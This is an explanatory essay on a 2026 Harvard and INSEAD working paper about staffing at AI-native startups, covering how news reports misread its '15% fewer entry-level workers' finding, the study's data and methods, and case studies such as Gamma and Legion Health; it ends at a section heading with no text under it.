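# The Harvard and INSEAD study of AI-native startups and entry-level workers

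## What did the study find, and what does "15% fewer juniors" mean?

*AI-Native Firms* (2026) is a working paper by Hyunjin Kim of INSEAD, an international business school with its main campus in France, and Rembrand Koning of Harvard Business School. It compares the staffing of AI-native startups, which are built around AI capabilities, with that of other startups of about the same age in the same industry. The AI-native startups have smaller teams. In proportion to their size, they employ more engineers and senior people, and fewer managers and entry-level workers. The finding about entry-level workers reached the general press in July 2026, usually as news that AI startups hire fewer juniors, or employ 15% fewer of them. This differs slightly from what Kim and Koning measured, but the difference is large enough to matter.

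The companies in the study are venture-backed startups, meaning young firms with high potential that have sold part of their ownership to investors (roughly the definition in *Venture capital*, a glossary entry from BDC, Canada's development bank). The main sample consists of nearly 2,900 startups that joined Y Combinator, an American programme, in its batches from winter 2020 to autumn 2024. Y Combinator gives each startup $500,000 and works closely with its founders for three months. It has funded more than 5,000 companies since 2005, according to its *Press & Media* page. Kim and Koning also studied a wider set of American startups that closed their first funding round between 2020 and 2024.

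They dated the paper 9 June 2026 and posted it on SSRN, a website where researchers share drafts before journal publication. Economists noticed it first. A Marginal Revolution blog post that month, *AI-Native Firms* (2026), reprinted the abstract, called the paper "very important work" and added that the results predate the newest AI tools. Forbes' *AI-native firms are flatter, leaner, and more valuable* (2026) followed on 28 June, with a title about company structure and value. Headlines began to focus on juniors in the first days of July, when other outlets repeated a Business Insider report. The emphasis has since shifted. In October, a Newsweek opinion piece, Teo's *AI-native companies are testing a leaner model of scale* (2026), cited the research, by way of Forbes, for its findings of smaller workforces and fewer management layers.

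### The headline results

For the figures in the abstract, Kim and Koning compare AI-native startups only with non-AI startups in the same industry that started or received funding in the same period. The AI-native startups are 25% smaller. Their share of engineers is 13% higher, and their shares of entry-level workers and managers are each roughly 15% lower. The abstract has no figure for senior staff, but Burleigh (2026) reports in the Fortune article *AI start-ups are snubbing entry-level talent in favor of Silicon Valley men* that their share is about 20% higher. Valuations, the prices investors put on whole companies, are comparable in the two groups.

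AI-native startups also have hierarchies that are half a seniority level flatter on average, as if every second startup had one level fewer than its counterpart. Hierarchy depth is the number of distinct seniority levels, out of seven, among a company's staff. *AI First companies*, a summary of the paper by the Belgian bank BNP Paribas Fortis, reports that the median AI-native company has three levels, one fewer than the median company in the reference group. This is compatible with an average gap of half a level, because medians of whole numbers tend to move in whole steps. According to the summary, AI-native startups are also thinner in commercial, operational, financial and administrative staff.

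In the Y Combinator sample, AI startups average about 13 employees and non-AI startups 42, according to *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*, an account of the paper in the human-resources trade publication HCAMag. That gap of nearly 70% shrinks to 25% when Kim and Koning compare startups within the same industry and cohort, probably in good part because AI startups are more common in recent batches and have had less time to grow. The raw gap therefore reflects differences in age and industry as well as any effect of AI on team size. In the wider set of venture-backed companies, the adjusted gap is 12%.

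Kim and Koning argue that the pattern reflects both AI changing how a company's own staff work (the process channel) and AI inside the product doing work that staff would otherwise do (the product channel). They present the results as correlations.

### Shares, hires and headcounts

According to the abstract, the "shares of entry-level workers and managers are each roughly 15% lower". The entry-level share is the number of people in entry-level jobs divided by the total number of people the company currently employs. Several outlets reported the result as something other than a difference in shares.

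The Next Web's *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors and more elites, Harvard study finds* presents the result as a finding about hiring in its headline and opening sentence, but later correctly reports "15% lower shares". Sina's *哈佛大学研究：AI原生初创企业减少入门级岗位招聘* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Business Insider story, also has a headline about AI-native startups reducing entry-level recruitment, while its text gives the proportion of junior staff. Burleigh instead described the result as a difference in headcount, writing that these companies employ "around 15% fewer entry-level workers than conventional start-ups".

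Labour statisticians distinguish hiring from employment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *JOLTS Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide to the American government's monthly survey of job openings and labour turnover, describes hires as a flow that includes every addition to the payroll over a month. Employment is a stock, measured at one moment. The entry-level share is one stock divided by another, and it changes not only when firms hire but also when juniors leave or are promoted. The Bureau does not count promotions within the same workplace as hires, although each one takes a person out of the entry-level group.

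Suppose two startups each hire five graduates in the same year. Eighteen months later, one promotes two of them and the other promotes nobody. The first now has three people in entry-level jobs and the second has five, even though they hired the same number. The entry-level share also depends on total headcount. A startup with five juniors among 20 employees has an entry-level share of 25%. If it then hires three experienced engineers, the share falls to about 22%, a relative drop of 13%, though it still has five juniors.

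The hiring headline is still a reasonable guess. Most of these companies are only a few years old, so nearly everyone there joined recently, and a low share of juniors among current employees probably reflects a low share among hires. But 15% is not an estimate of the difference in hiring, which would require counting entry-level hires over a period, separately from promotions and departures. Phrases such as "turning away young workers", which appears under the photograph in Burleigh's article, imply rejected applicants, and a count of current staff doesn't include them. Such phrases also equate youth with junior rank, but a 40-year-old career changer can hold an entry-level job.

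The 15% is a difference between the two groups of companies that Kim and Koning compare, not a decline over time. The Chinese headline about startups "reducing" recruitment and Burleigh's statement that entry-level workers "are being scrubbed from the org charts" both suggest that the jobs once existed at these companies. But an AI-native startup with few juniors may have had few from the day it opened.

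Both articles place the study next to other kinds of figures, which makes the confusion easy. Burleigh also cites data from Pave, which sells software for managing pay. At large public technology companies, workers aged 21 to 25 fell from 15% of the workforce in January 2023 to 6.8% in August 2025. Those numbers show a fall over time, but they cover different companies and sort workers by age instead of rank. The 15% is the starting share, and it matches Kim and Koning's figure only by coincidence. The Next Web adds that recent graduates make up 7% of new hires at major technology companies, which is a share of the people being hired, not of all employees.

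### From a percentage to a number of people

"15% lower" has a second ambiguity, because the entry-level share is itself a percentage. Kim and Koning's 15% is a relative difference. In percentage points, the plain difference between two percentages, HCAMag reports that the share is down by roughly four. Statistics Finland's *Per cent vs percentage point* illustrates the distinction with inflation, where a drop from three per cent to two is a drop of one percentage point, but also of 33.3 per cent. A reader who takes the 15% for percentage points will think the startups have almost no juniors.

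If four percentage points amount to 15% of the entry-level share at non-AI startups, that share must be about 27% (4 ÷ 0.15), and the share at AI-native startups about 23%. These are estimates, because both inputs are rounded. A true gap of 3.5 points would put the non-AI share at 23%, and a gap of 4.5 points would put it at 30%. In any of these cases, entry-level workers still make up roughly a fifth to a quarter of an AI-native team.

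The share doesn't measure team size, however, and AI-native teams are smaller. The following example combines the two differences, but it is an illustration, not a result from the paper.

A conventional startup with 20 employees would have about 5.4 entry-level workers, or 27% of its staff. An AI-native startup in the same industry and cohort would be 25% smaller, with 15 employees, and about 3.5 of them (23%) would be entry-level. That is roughly 36% fewer, more than double the 15% in the news reports. Burleigh's "15% fewer entry-level workers" would be correct if both companies had the same number of staff. With 20 employees, for example, the AI-native startup would have 4.6 entry-level workers instead of 5.4.

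Most of the difference in this example comes from team size. If the AI-native startup had kept the conventional mix of 27% juniors, its 15 employees would include about four juniors, 1.4 fewer than at the larger company. The change in the mix removes only another 0.6. Headlines about AI startups employing fewer juniors therefore mostly reflect smaller teams overall.

The same arithmetic works without the 27% base. A team at 75% of the usual size, with an entry-level share at 85% of the usual level, has 0.75 × 0.85, or about 64%, of the usual number of juniors. The table applies this calculation to managers, engineers and senior staff. Its middle column lists the differences in share from the abstract and, for senior staff, from Burleigh's article. The last column is calculated.

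| Group | Difference in share of staff | Implied difference in number of people, if the team is 25% smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Entry-level workers | about 15% lower | about 36% fewer |
| Managers | about 15% lower | about 36% fewer |
| Engineers | 13% higher | about 15% fewer |
| Senior staff | about 20% higher | about 10% fewer |

AI-native startups have a 13% higher share of engineers than their conventional counterparts, but their teams are 25% smaller, so they employ fewer engineers. The Next Web's description of them as "employing 13% more engineers" again mistakes a share for a headcount, and this time the mistake reverses the result. On this arithmetic, Kim and Koning's figures show that AI-native startups have higher shares of engineers and senior staff but fewer people in every group.

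These estimates are rough because Kim and Koning's percentages are averages over many companies, and multiplying averages does not give an exact result. The true gap in the number of juniors could be wider or narrower than 36%, depending on whether juniors cluster in the larger startups of each group. The result also depends heavily on the difference in team size. If AI-native teams are 12% smaller, as in the wider set of venture-backed companies, and the difference in the share of juniors is still 15%, an AI-native startup would have about 25% fewer entry-level workers than a comparable company.

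## How did the researchers identify and compare AI-native startups?

The 25% and 12% gaps come from two different samples, and Kim and Koning had to identify AI-native companies differently in each. They then looked up the companies' staff in a workforce database and compared startups from the same industry and period. Their choices at each step affect the results.

### Labelling the companies

The Y Combinator sample contains 2,891 startups from 11 batches. Y Combinator's public directory labels its companies with short tags describing what they do. Kim and Koning treated a startup as AI-native if it had an AI tag. That gave them 990 AI-native startups (34%) and a comparison group of 1,901.

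The tags are informal. Y Combinator's directory (2026) tags the startup Scope, which shows companies when AI agents choose their products over a competitor's, as "generative-ai", "b2b" and "ai". Records of the summer 2024 batch on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and AI models, show zero to five tags per company. A startup without tags falls into the comparison group regardless of what it does. A startup that uses only a related tag, such as "Machine Learning", might too. A separate Y Combinator page (2026) lists 194 startups under that tag.

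Another method is to classify companies by what they write about themselves. For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), a study of which tasks workers would like to automate, researchers used a language model to classify the descriptions of 5,156 Y Combinator companies. The model labeled 1,723 of them, or 33%, as AI-related. This share isn't directly comparable to Kim and Koning's 34%, because 5,156 is roughly the number of companies Y Combinator has funded since 2005, and AI startups were rarer in the early years. Among startups from 2020 to 2024, the same method would probably label well over a third as AI-related, including some in Kim and Koning's comparison group.

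The second, wider sample of American startups comes from PitchBook, a commercial database of private companies and their investors. HCAMag reports that the sample includes tens of thousands of companies. Most of them never went through Y Combinator and have no tag, so Kim and Koning trained a classifier to estimate from a company's description how likely it is to be an AI startup. An OpenAI model first turns the description into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then converts the list into a probability. The researchers presumably trained the classifier on the Y Combinator startups and their tags.

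Its AUC is 0.81. AUC is short for "area under the curve", and the curve in question plots how many AI startups a classifier catches against how many false alarms it raises, as the cut-off moves. The number also has a simpler interpretation. If someone picks one AI startup and one non-AI startup at random, the AUC is the probability that the classifier gives the AI startup the higher score:

AUC = P(score of the AI startup > score of the non-AI startup)

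An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The classifier's AUC of 0.81 means it puts about one pair in five in the wrong order. Kim and Koning measured the AUC by cross-validation, testing the classifier on companies they had held back from its training.

### Counting staff from online profiles

Kim and Koning took their staff data from Revelio Labs, which compiles employment records from public profiles on sites such as LinkedIn. The records, as of January 2025, covered 2,233 of the 2,891 Y Combinator startups, or 77%.

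Revelio starts with what people write about their own jobs. Its software removes fake and duplicate accounts, links different spellings of an employer's name, and sorts job titles into occupations using people's listed skills and job descriptions. It then adjusts for workers who have no profile. In an example from Revelio Labs' *Methodologies*, 90% of American engineers have a profile, so each one in the data counts as 1.1 people, while only 25% of German nurses have one, so each counts as four. Another model estimates recent moves that people have not yet added to their profiles. These adjustments produce decimal headcounts, according to Revelio Labs' *FAQs*.

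Revelio also estimates seniority, which matters most for the finding about juniors. It averages one score based on the person's title, company and industry, one based on their job history, and one based on their age. It then assigns the person to one of seven levels: entry, junior, associate, manager, director, executive or senior executive. Typical entry-level titles are accounting intern, software engineer trainee and paralegal.

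Age is therefore part of the measure. A 40-year-old career changer in a trainee job may score above entry level, and a 23-year-old "head of growth" may score below what the title suggests. This reduces the distortion from inflated titles but doesn't remove it. If AI-native startups gave their juniors grander titles than other startups, their entry-level share would look lower even if the workers were the same.

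Revelio's data misses some workers because it relies on online profiles. These over-represent white-collar jobs, larger firms and big cities, according to Revelio Labs' *Revelio Public Labor Statistics (RPLS) Methodology* (2025). They also over-represent younger people, according to Raymond and Dillon's *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), a study of how an AI coding assistant affected hiring at large companies. So a junior engineer in San Francisco is probably in the data, but a part-time support worker or a courier may not be. Conventional startups have more operational staff, so Revelio may miss more of their workers, and the real gap in team size could be wider than 25%. Revelio uses weights to correct for missing profiles by occupation and location, which works on average but not necessarily for a particular startup. It can also scale a company's numbers to the headcount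 in its annual filings, but young startups don't publish these filings.

Contractors can distort the count too. Revelio includes them, but it can assign them to a startup only if they list it on their profiles. People at an outside support agency will usually list the agency. A startup that outsources its help desk therefore looks smaller than one that runs its own, even if both have the same number of people answering customers.

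Matching company names to Revelio's records is another source of error. Revelio assigns a probability to each possible match and picks the most probable one. When Raymond and Dillon had a reviewer check 100 matches that Revelio's algorithm had made by name, 83 were correct and 16 pointed to the wrong firm. Kim and Koning's matches may be more accurate if they supplied web addresses as well as names, or less accurate because young startups tend to have short names and change them. They also could not match 658 startups, many of which had probably closed or had hardly any staff with profiles. If AI startups are over-represented among the tiny ones, the analysis leaves out some of the smallest AI teams and understates the gap.

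Revelio's headcounts for large companies are reasonable but far from exact. Raymond and Dillon compared them with headcounts in annual filings and found a correlation of 0.76 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. For year-to-year changes, the correlation was 0.58. Their firms have more than 8,000 employees on average, but errors matter more in a startup with 13, where one missing profile is 8% of the workforce. Revelio leaves companies with fewer than five profiles out of its own national statistics to reduce noise. Berry, Maloney and Neumark (2024) found that LinkedIn data give reasonably reliable figures for race, ethnicity and gender within companies, which is some support for using profiles to measure the make-up of a workforce. But they did not study rank, which is harder to define.

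### The comparison as an equation

A simple version of Kim and Koning's comparison is the regression

ln(staffᵢ) = α(industry, cohort) + β × AIᵢ + εᵢ

- **ln(staffᵢ)** is the natural logarithm of the headcount of startup *i*. Using logarithms turns differences into proportions and gives very large companies less influence.
- **α(industry, cohort)** is a separate baseline for every combination of industry and cohort, such as healthcare startups from the winter 2022 batch. It absorbs whatever the startups in that group have in common, including their approximate age.
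- **AIᵢ** is 1 if the startup is AI-native and 0 if it isn't.
- **β** is the average difference between AI-native and other startups within the same group. A 25% smaller team corresponds to a β of about −0.29, because e to the power of −0.29 is about 0.75.
- **εᵢ** is everything else that makes a startup larger or smaller than its baseline, from the founders' plans to luck.

For the other results, another measure, such as the entry-level share, replaces headcount on the left side of the equation. For the entry-level share, β is a difference of about −4 percentage points.

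Only groups that contain both kinds of startup contribute to β. In an ordinary regression, a group's weight is proportional to n × p × (1 − p), where n is the number of startups and p is the proportion that are AI-native. A group of 20 startups has a weight of 5 if half of them are AI-native, 1.8 if two of them are, and zero if none are.

How well the comparison works depends on how finely it divides industries. The summer 2024 records on Hugging Face have eight industries and 42 subindustries. Across 11 batches, the eight industries would make 88 groups of about 25 matched startups each. The 42 subindustries would make 462 groups of about five, and many would contain only AI-native startups or only other startups. Broad industries avoid that problem, but they group a chain of clinics with a company selling scheduling software to hospitals.

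### Why the raw gap is so much larger

The raw averages of 13 and 42 workers are much further apart than the 25% difference between comparable companies, and an invented example shows how this can happen. It has 200 startups in two cohorts, and in each cohort the AI startups have teams exactly 25% smaller than the others.

| Cohort | Non-AI startups | Their average staff | AI startups | Their average staff |
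|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 90 | 60 | 10 | 45 |
| Newer | 40 | 12 | 60 | 9 |
| Both | 130 | 45 | 70 | 14 |

Across all ages, the AI startups are 69% smaller on average, as in the real sample. Most of them are new and therefore small, while most of the non-AI startups are older and have had years to hire. The regression accounts for this by comparing startups of similar age, 45 employees with 60 and 9 with 12.

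The real batches follow a similar pattern. According to Axented's page for founders, more than half of the startups in the winter 2024 batch worked on AI, nearly double the proportion a year earlier and nearly triple that of winter 2021. New startups are also small, and no company in the Hugging Face records for summer 2024 lists a team of more than 15.

A few large companies can also pull up a raw average. If 19 startups had 20 employees each and one had 446, the average would be about 41, while the median would be 20. Intellect, a mental health company that relies on human therapists, has 446 employees. Kim and Koning contrast it with Legion Health, an AI psychiatry company with 28. Intellect is about 16 times as large, while the typical difference in the study is 25%. The pair therefore illustrates how AI might replace staff but doesn't show the average effect, although Meyer calls it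 "the entire argument in a single comparison" in a blog post on the paper, *The Org Chart Lean Spent Decades Flattening, AI Just Skipped*.

The adjustment accounts only for industry and cohort. AI-native startups may also have different founders or attract different investors, and these differences, rather than AI, could explain some or all of the gap.

### Why the gap is smaller in the PitchBook sample

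In the PitchBook sample, AI-native startups are 12% smaller than non-AI startups, about half the gap among Y Combinator companies. Classifier errors could explain much of the difference between the two samples. When the classifier puts some AI startups in the non-AI group and some non-AI startups in the AI group, the groups become more alike and the measured gap shrinks.

A rough calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose the classifier's scores follow bell curves of equal width for AI and non-AI startups. With an AUC of 0.81, a cut-off halfway between the two curves would sort about 73% of each group correctly. If 34% of all startups are AI-native, as in the Y Combinator sample, only 59% of the startups labelled AI would actually be AI-native, and so would 16% of those labelled non-AI. The measured difference would then be about 43% of the true one on the logarithmic scale,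 so a true gap of 25% would appear as roughly 12%.

The close agreement with the reported figure may be a coincidence. Most of this dilution would disappear if Kim and Koning used the probabilities themselves in the regression instead of a cut-off, and the probabilities are accurate. Random errors should also shrink every other difference between the groups, but the gap in the share of engineers is larger in the PitchBook sample, at 18 percentage points compared with 5 among Y Combinator startups.

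That could mean the classifier's errors are not random. Descriptions full of technical language may get high AI scores, so the classifier would tend to select companies with many engineers whether or not they build on AI. The comparison groups probably differ as well. Most Y Combinator startups make software, and even those without AI employ many engineers. Venture capital as a whole also funds drug developers and consumer brands, which need other kinds of staff.

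The PitchBook comparison also controls less well for age. Startups in a Y Combinator batch are at a similar early stage, but companies that closed their first funding round in the same year may be six months or five years old. If AI startups are younger, the weaker control should widen the PitchBook gap, so it can't explain why that gap is smaller.

The effect may also be weaker outside Y Combinator. The 25% figure describes companies from that one selective programme, so 12% is the better starting point for American venture-backed startups in general, though classification errors may have lowered it.

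### One person in a team of 13

In a startup with 13 workers, each person makes up 7.7% of the staff. Hiring or losing one junior worker, or recording one at the wrong seniority level, changes the entry-level share by almost twice the four-point gap that Kim and Koning found.

Random errors of this kind mostly cancel out over many companies. If Revelio matched AI-native and other startups at the same rate, the analysis includes about 760 AI-native ones. With 13 people in each, chance would typically move their average entry-level share by only about 0.4 points. Systematic errors, such as those more common at AI-native startups, could matter much more. Suppose Revelio rated one junior employee too senior at every second AI-native startup of that size, perhaps because of a grand job title, but not at other startups. The average entry-level share at AI-native startups would then fall by 3.8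 points, almost the whole gap.

Small teams also have a lower share of juniors because founders make up more of the headcount, which is unrelated to AI. Suppose each startup has two founders and 30% of its other staff are entry-level. The entry-level share is then 27% in a team of 20 and 26% in a team of 15. With the same 25% reduction in size, from eight people to six, the share falls from 22.5% to 20%. Depending on the typical team size, this effect could explain between a quarter and more than half of the four-point gap, even if the startups don't differ in whom they hire. Comparing only companies with the same headcount would remove it.

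Hierarchy depth has the same weakness, because a team of three cannot have more than three seniority levels. AI-native startups have smaller teams, so some of the difference in depth would appear even if they were organised like other startups.

### What the tags and the date leave out

Founders choose their own tags, and after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 they had good reason to present themselves to investors as AI companies. Startups that add the tag only for marketing make the AI group look more like the comparison group, which shrinks the measured gap.

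Changes of direction could have the opposite effect. A startup from 2021 might have dropped its first product, laid off most of its staff and started again with an AI product in 2024. It would count as an AI-native company from the 2021 batch even though it is effectively much younger, and its small team would make the gap look larger. The tag alone doesn't show whether a company worked on AI from the start.

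The staff records date from January 2025, only months after the youngest startups in the sample joined Y Combinator. Older AI-native startups seem to have smaller teams too, since BNP Paribas Fortis reports that AI-native teams are smaller throughout their development.

The date matters more for the technology, because the workers in the data joined their companies by the start of 2025, when coding assistants mainly completed lines of code and answered questions. Coding agents, which carry out longer programming tasks on their own, spread later. Raymond and Dillon date the enterprise versions of two leading tools to August 2025 (Anthropic's Claude Code) and October 2025 (Cursor). Startups can adopt such tools sooner because they don't need a long approval process, but the models have also improved. On SWE-bench, which tests whether AI models can fix real software problems, the best models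 solved under 5% of the tasks in 2023 and nearly 80% by early 2026.

It's unclear whether newer data would show a larger gap. Agents could let AI-native startups get by with even fewer juniors, but conventional startups can buy the same agents, and the gap would narrow if they cut junior jobs too.

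## Do the smaller teams come from staff using AI or from AI in the product?

A startup may need fewer people because its staff work with AI tools such as ChatGPT or the coding assistant GitHub Copilot (the process channel), or because AI in its product does the work (the product channel). For example, a tutoring company uses the process channel if its tutors prepare lessons with ChatGPT, and the product channel if it sells an AI tutor.

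The difference in team size between the two approaches grows as a company gains customers. Suppose a startup needs one support worker for every 20 customers. If AI tools make the support workers 30% more productive, each can look after 26 customers. If the product handles 90% of requests, each can look after 200.

| Customers | Staff without AI | Staff with AI tools | Staff with AI in the product |
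|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 30 | 25 | 12 |
| 4,000 | 210 | 164 | 30 |

To serve ten times as many customers, the company still has to hire 139 people if its staff use AI tools, but only 18 if AI is in the product. In EO's video interview *How Top 1% AI-Native Organizations Actually Make Money*, Koning describes growth with AI in the product as scaling "with compute rather than head count".

### How Kim and Koning tested the two channels

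To test whether staff using AI explains the smaller teams, Kim and Koning searched startups' job postings for the names of AI tools that employees use, including ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. AI-native startups name such tools at about 2.6 times the rate of other startups, according to HCAMag. But naming them does not predict a smaller team once Kim and Koning control for other variables. It doesn't predict a flatter hierarchy either, according to Buteau, who wrote a detailed online summary of the paper.

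To study AI in the product, the researchers used a language model to sort startups by what that AI does. Buteau reports that 43% of the AI-tagged Y Combinator startups aim to automate whole tasks, 24% help workers do their tasks, and 15% provide infrastructure that other companies build on. HCAMag reports that startups with AI in the product have about ten fewer staff than otherwise comparable ones.

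In the paper's abstract, Kim and Koning call AI in the product "a primary way" in which startups do knowledge work without large teams. HCAMag goes further than the paper, concluding that only AI in the product explains the differences between the two groups.

The ten-person difference is weaker evidence than it seems, because AI-native startups and startups with AI in the product are largely the same companies. The three product categories cover 82% of the AI-tagged startups. The main gap of 25%, applied to the non-AI startups' average headcount of 42, is also about ten people. The product test may therefore mostly measure the main gap again, and anything else that keeps AI-native teams small would affect it too. Comparing AI-native startups with each other would be more informative. If AI in the product is an important reason for the smaller teams, startups that automate whole tasks should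 have smaller teams than those that sell infrastructure to developers.

### A much larger gap in services

The gap is widest in what Kim and Koning call "services-delivery" industries, which include healthcare and media. AI-native startups there have about 30% as many employees as non-AI startups in the same industry and cohort, according to HCAMag. Buteau adds that their hierarchies are nearly a full level flatter, compared with half a level in the whole sample. Kim and Koning attribute the wider gap to AI products doing work, such as tutoring and customer support, that used to require large staffs.

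This result could account for much of the overall gap. On the regression's logarithmic scale, a team at 30% of the usual size counts as −1.20 and one at 75% as −0.29. If services startups had about 24% of the weight in the comparison, they would produce the entire 25% gap (0.24 × −1.20 ≈ −0.29), and AI-native startups in other industries would be no smaller than their peers. If services startups had 10% of the weight, those in other industries would be about 17% smaller than their peers.

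AI-native and conventional services startups often sell different things. An AI algebra tutor differs from a human one in price and probably in quality, and some of its customers would never have paid for a person. Part of the 70% gap is the difference between a software business and a staffing business, a difference that existed long before generative AI.

### The jobs these startups never created

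The paper's case studies show more concretely which jobs AI might replace.

Gamma makes software that turns a written prompt into a presentation. It had about 30 employees, millions of users and, according to Meyer, $50 million in annual revenue within two years. A company that designed presentations to order would need people to discuss each request, write the text, design the slides and revise them. Gamma's users do all of this with the software, so the company never hired copywriters and designers to do it for them.

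Those jobs probably would not have existed otherwise. Koning says in the EO interview that without generative AI, Gamma might need tens or even hundreds of thousands of graphic designers and its economics "would collapse", so nobody would have built that company. Gamma's actual competitors are Microsoft and Google, according to *Grant Lee* (Lee, Moore and Wang, 2025), an interview with Gamma's chief executive published by one of the company's investors. Most people who use PowerPoint make their own slides, so compared with PowerPoint, Gamma saves office workers' time more than it replaces designers.

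Gamma's history is better evidence than the comparison with a design agency. The company ignored AI for its first two years, and Lee and colleagues mention a team of only seven that refused to grow while competitors hired, so it had reasons other than AI for staying small. Then it rebuilt the product around AI. The first 60,000 signups had taken eight months, and the next 60,000 took less than a week, according to Ben's Bites' *Gamma’s rise to 50 million users*. Signups rose from about 250 a day to more than 8,500, an increase too large and sudden to come from employees working faster. By late 2025 the company had more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue and about 50 employees, according to The Next Web's *The $2.1 Billion “worst idea ever”* (2026). Gamma's history shows that AI in a product can help a company add customers much faster than it adds staff, but it doesn't show that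 AI made the team smaller.

Fazeshift automates accounts receivable, the work of invoicing customers and collecting what they owe. According to the paper, it has ten employees. Meyer explains that a conventional software vendor would need more because someone must program each client's unusual cases, and operations staff must resolve whatever the software can't. Fazeshift uses AI agents for both tasks.

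However, the conventional vendor sells software for a client's finance staff to use, while Fazeshift sells the finished work. In its launch post, Fazeshift promises to handle the process "without the need for a single employee" and says that most companies have a whole team for it. Many of the missing jobs would therefore have been at its clients, so they don't appear in a count of the startup's own staff. BNP Paribas Fortis, discussing the paper in general, also says that AI in the product often means less human labour at customers as well as at the startup.

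Fazeshift is also very young. Y Combinator's *Fazeshift* lists it in the summer 2024 batch, so it had left the programme only months before the January 2025 staff records. A team of ten is normal for a startup that age, with or without AI.

### Legion Health and Intellect

The largest contrast is between Legion Health, with 28 employees, and Intellect, with 446. The two companies have different customers and offer different kinds of care, although Meyer describes them as "Same market, same underlying service". They would count as peers in a comparison by broad industry and cohort, because both provide mental health care and joined Y Combinator in summer 2021.

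Intellect would need far more people than Legion even if neither used AI. Legion is an American psychiatry clinic that bills patients' health insurance. Intellect is based in Singapore and provides mental health care mainly through employers. Its services range from coaching to psychotherapy, and in 2024 it opened its third and largest clinic, according to Intellect's *Redefining Care* (2024). Y Combinator (2026) lists nine offices for Intellect and customers that include insurers and governments.

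Legion is also a poor example of the product channel. In an earlier launch post, Legion Health described itself as a network of psychiatric providers that it hires directly and supports with AI agents to reduce their administrative work. The founders write on its company page, Y Combinator's *Legion Health*, that most of the value had come from automating more than 95% of the clinic's administration. AI first carried out a clinical task on its own in 2026, when Legion began automated prescription renewals in Utah. The system only refills existing prescriptions for stable patients and doesn't diagnose or prescribe new medication, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care*.

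In January 2025, Legion's patients were paying for treatment by human psychiatrists, while AI handled scheduling, billing and records. This is closer to the process channel. Legion avoided creating front-desk and back-office jobs, but it still needed psychiatrists. The two channels are hard to separate in any service business, because customers are buying the staff's work.

The headcounts are uncertain too. Intellect's chief executive put its staff at just over 200 in FedEx's *This 28-Year-Old CEO Is Transforming Mental Healthcare In Asia* (2024), less than half the paper's figure. Revelio may have included outside therapists who name Intellect on their profiles, or scaled up its counts for occupations in which few people have profiles. Y Combinator's directory also has a lower figure for Legion, at 11. The ratio of Intellect's staff to Legion's is similar, though, at 16 to 1 in the paper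 and 18 to 1 in the directory.

MindFi is a closer match for Intellect. It comes from the same batch and city and also offers mental health support to workers in Asia. Y Combinator's *MindFi* gives its team size as 25, an eighth of Intellect's 200. MindFi describes its platform as "AI-assisted", but Intellect's directory entry also calls its services "AI-powered". None of Intellect's tags mention AI. Intellect's team may be larger simply because it has won more customers.

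### What job postings can miss

A job posting describes the person a company wants to hire, not the tools its current staff use. Engineers may use Cursor every day at a startup whose postings never mention it. Another startup may mention ChatGPT because the new engineer will build a product on the same technology. Larger companies also post more jobs, so they have more chances to name a tool. If Kim and Koning counted whether a company had ever named one, this would tend to hide a link between AI tools and small teams.

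Two other studies suggest that job postings are a weak signal of AI use. Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, measured how many of a startup's tasks generative AI can do. After ChatGPT's release, the share of postings mentioning AI rose only about 1.4 percentage points more at startups where it could do every task than at startups where it could do none. Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, searched the web for evidence that startups use AI internally. Only 25% of the sources they found were job postings, compared with 36% that were company blogs. They warn that even this wider search probably misses many startups that use AI internally, because startups are less likely to advertise their internal tools than their products.

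Widespread use makes the problem worse. Suppose 80 out of 100 startups use AI tools, the tools cut a team from 20 people to 16, and 10 of the startups that use them name them in postings. Of the 90 startups that don't name the tools, 70 also use them, so the average team has 16 people in the first group and 16.9 in the second. The measured gap is only 5%, even though the tools eliminated a fifth of the jobs at every company that uses them, and it would be zero if every startup used them.

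The control variables could hide some of the effect of staff using AI. AI-native startups name AI tools much more often in job postings, so tool use and AI products tend to go together. When a regression includes both, the more accurately measured one usually picks up some of the other's effect. Product descriptions show what a company sells more directly than job postings show how its staff work. The regression would therefore tend to attribute more of the difference in team size to the product, even if both effects were equally strong.

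In the job-posting test, startups looking for people who use AI tools don't have smaller teams than similar startups. This is weak evidence about how many jobs the tools have replaced, partly because a startup can name a tool in a posting without reorganising work around it. Founders learned to do that kind of reorganising in a field experiment that Koning describes in the EO interview.

### Smaller teams at startups that use AI internally

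Bena and colleagues measured the two channels separately and got a different result. They classified American startups founded between 2020 and 2024 by whether the companies used generative AI in their own operations and whether their products depended on it. A startup could belong to both groups. They counted each company's employees at the end of its founding year.

| Type of startup | Average staff, founded before 2022 | Average staff, founded after 2022 | Change |
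|---|---|---|---|
| Uses AI internally | 7.56 | 5.35 | −29% |
| Sells AI products | 4.69 | 3.87 | −17% |

Startups without AI products started at about the same size in both periods, and those with no sign of internal AI use had around four to five employees throughout. Team size therefore fell more among startups that use AI internally than among those that sell it, the opposite of what one would expect if only AI in the product mattered.

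This doesn't necessarily contradict Kim and Koning. Even after the decline, startups that use AI internally had slightly more employees than those with no sign of using it. So a study that compares the two groups at a single point in time would not find smaller teams at the startups using AI. The decline appears only in comparisons between newer and older startups.

The comparison over time uses simple averages, and because the groups overlap, some of the decline among internal users could come from their products. Larger startups also leave more traces online, so the web search may have found mainly the larger users, especially among older companies. Still, Gupta and colleagues found that employment also fell at exposed startups without AI products, a decline that AI in the product can't easily explain.

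Some founders attribute their small teams to AI tools. *Built to stay small*, a Bloomberg report in The Star, says that Shortwave, which makes AI email software, went from 15 employees to six after parting with people whose use of AI wasn't good enough. At Daydream, a fashion-shopping startup, product managers build prototypes with coding assistants instead of waiting for engineers. Its co-founder says the company would have needed "so many more people" three or four years earlier. Founders of AI companies have an interest in crediting AI, but Shortwave's cut at least shows that expectations about how staff use AI can affect headcount.

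### Why the product channel remains plausible

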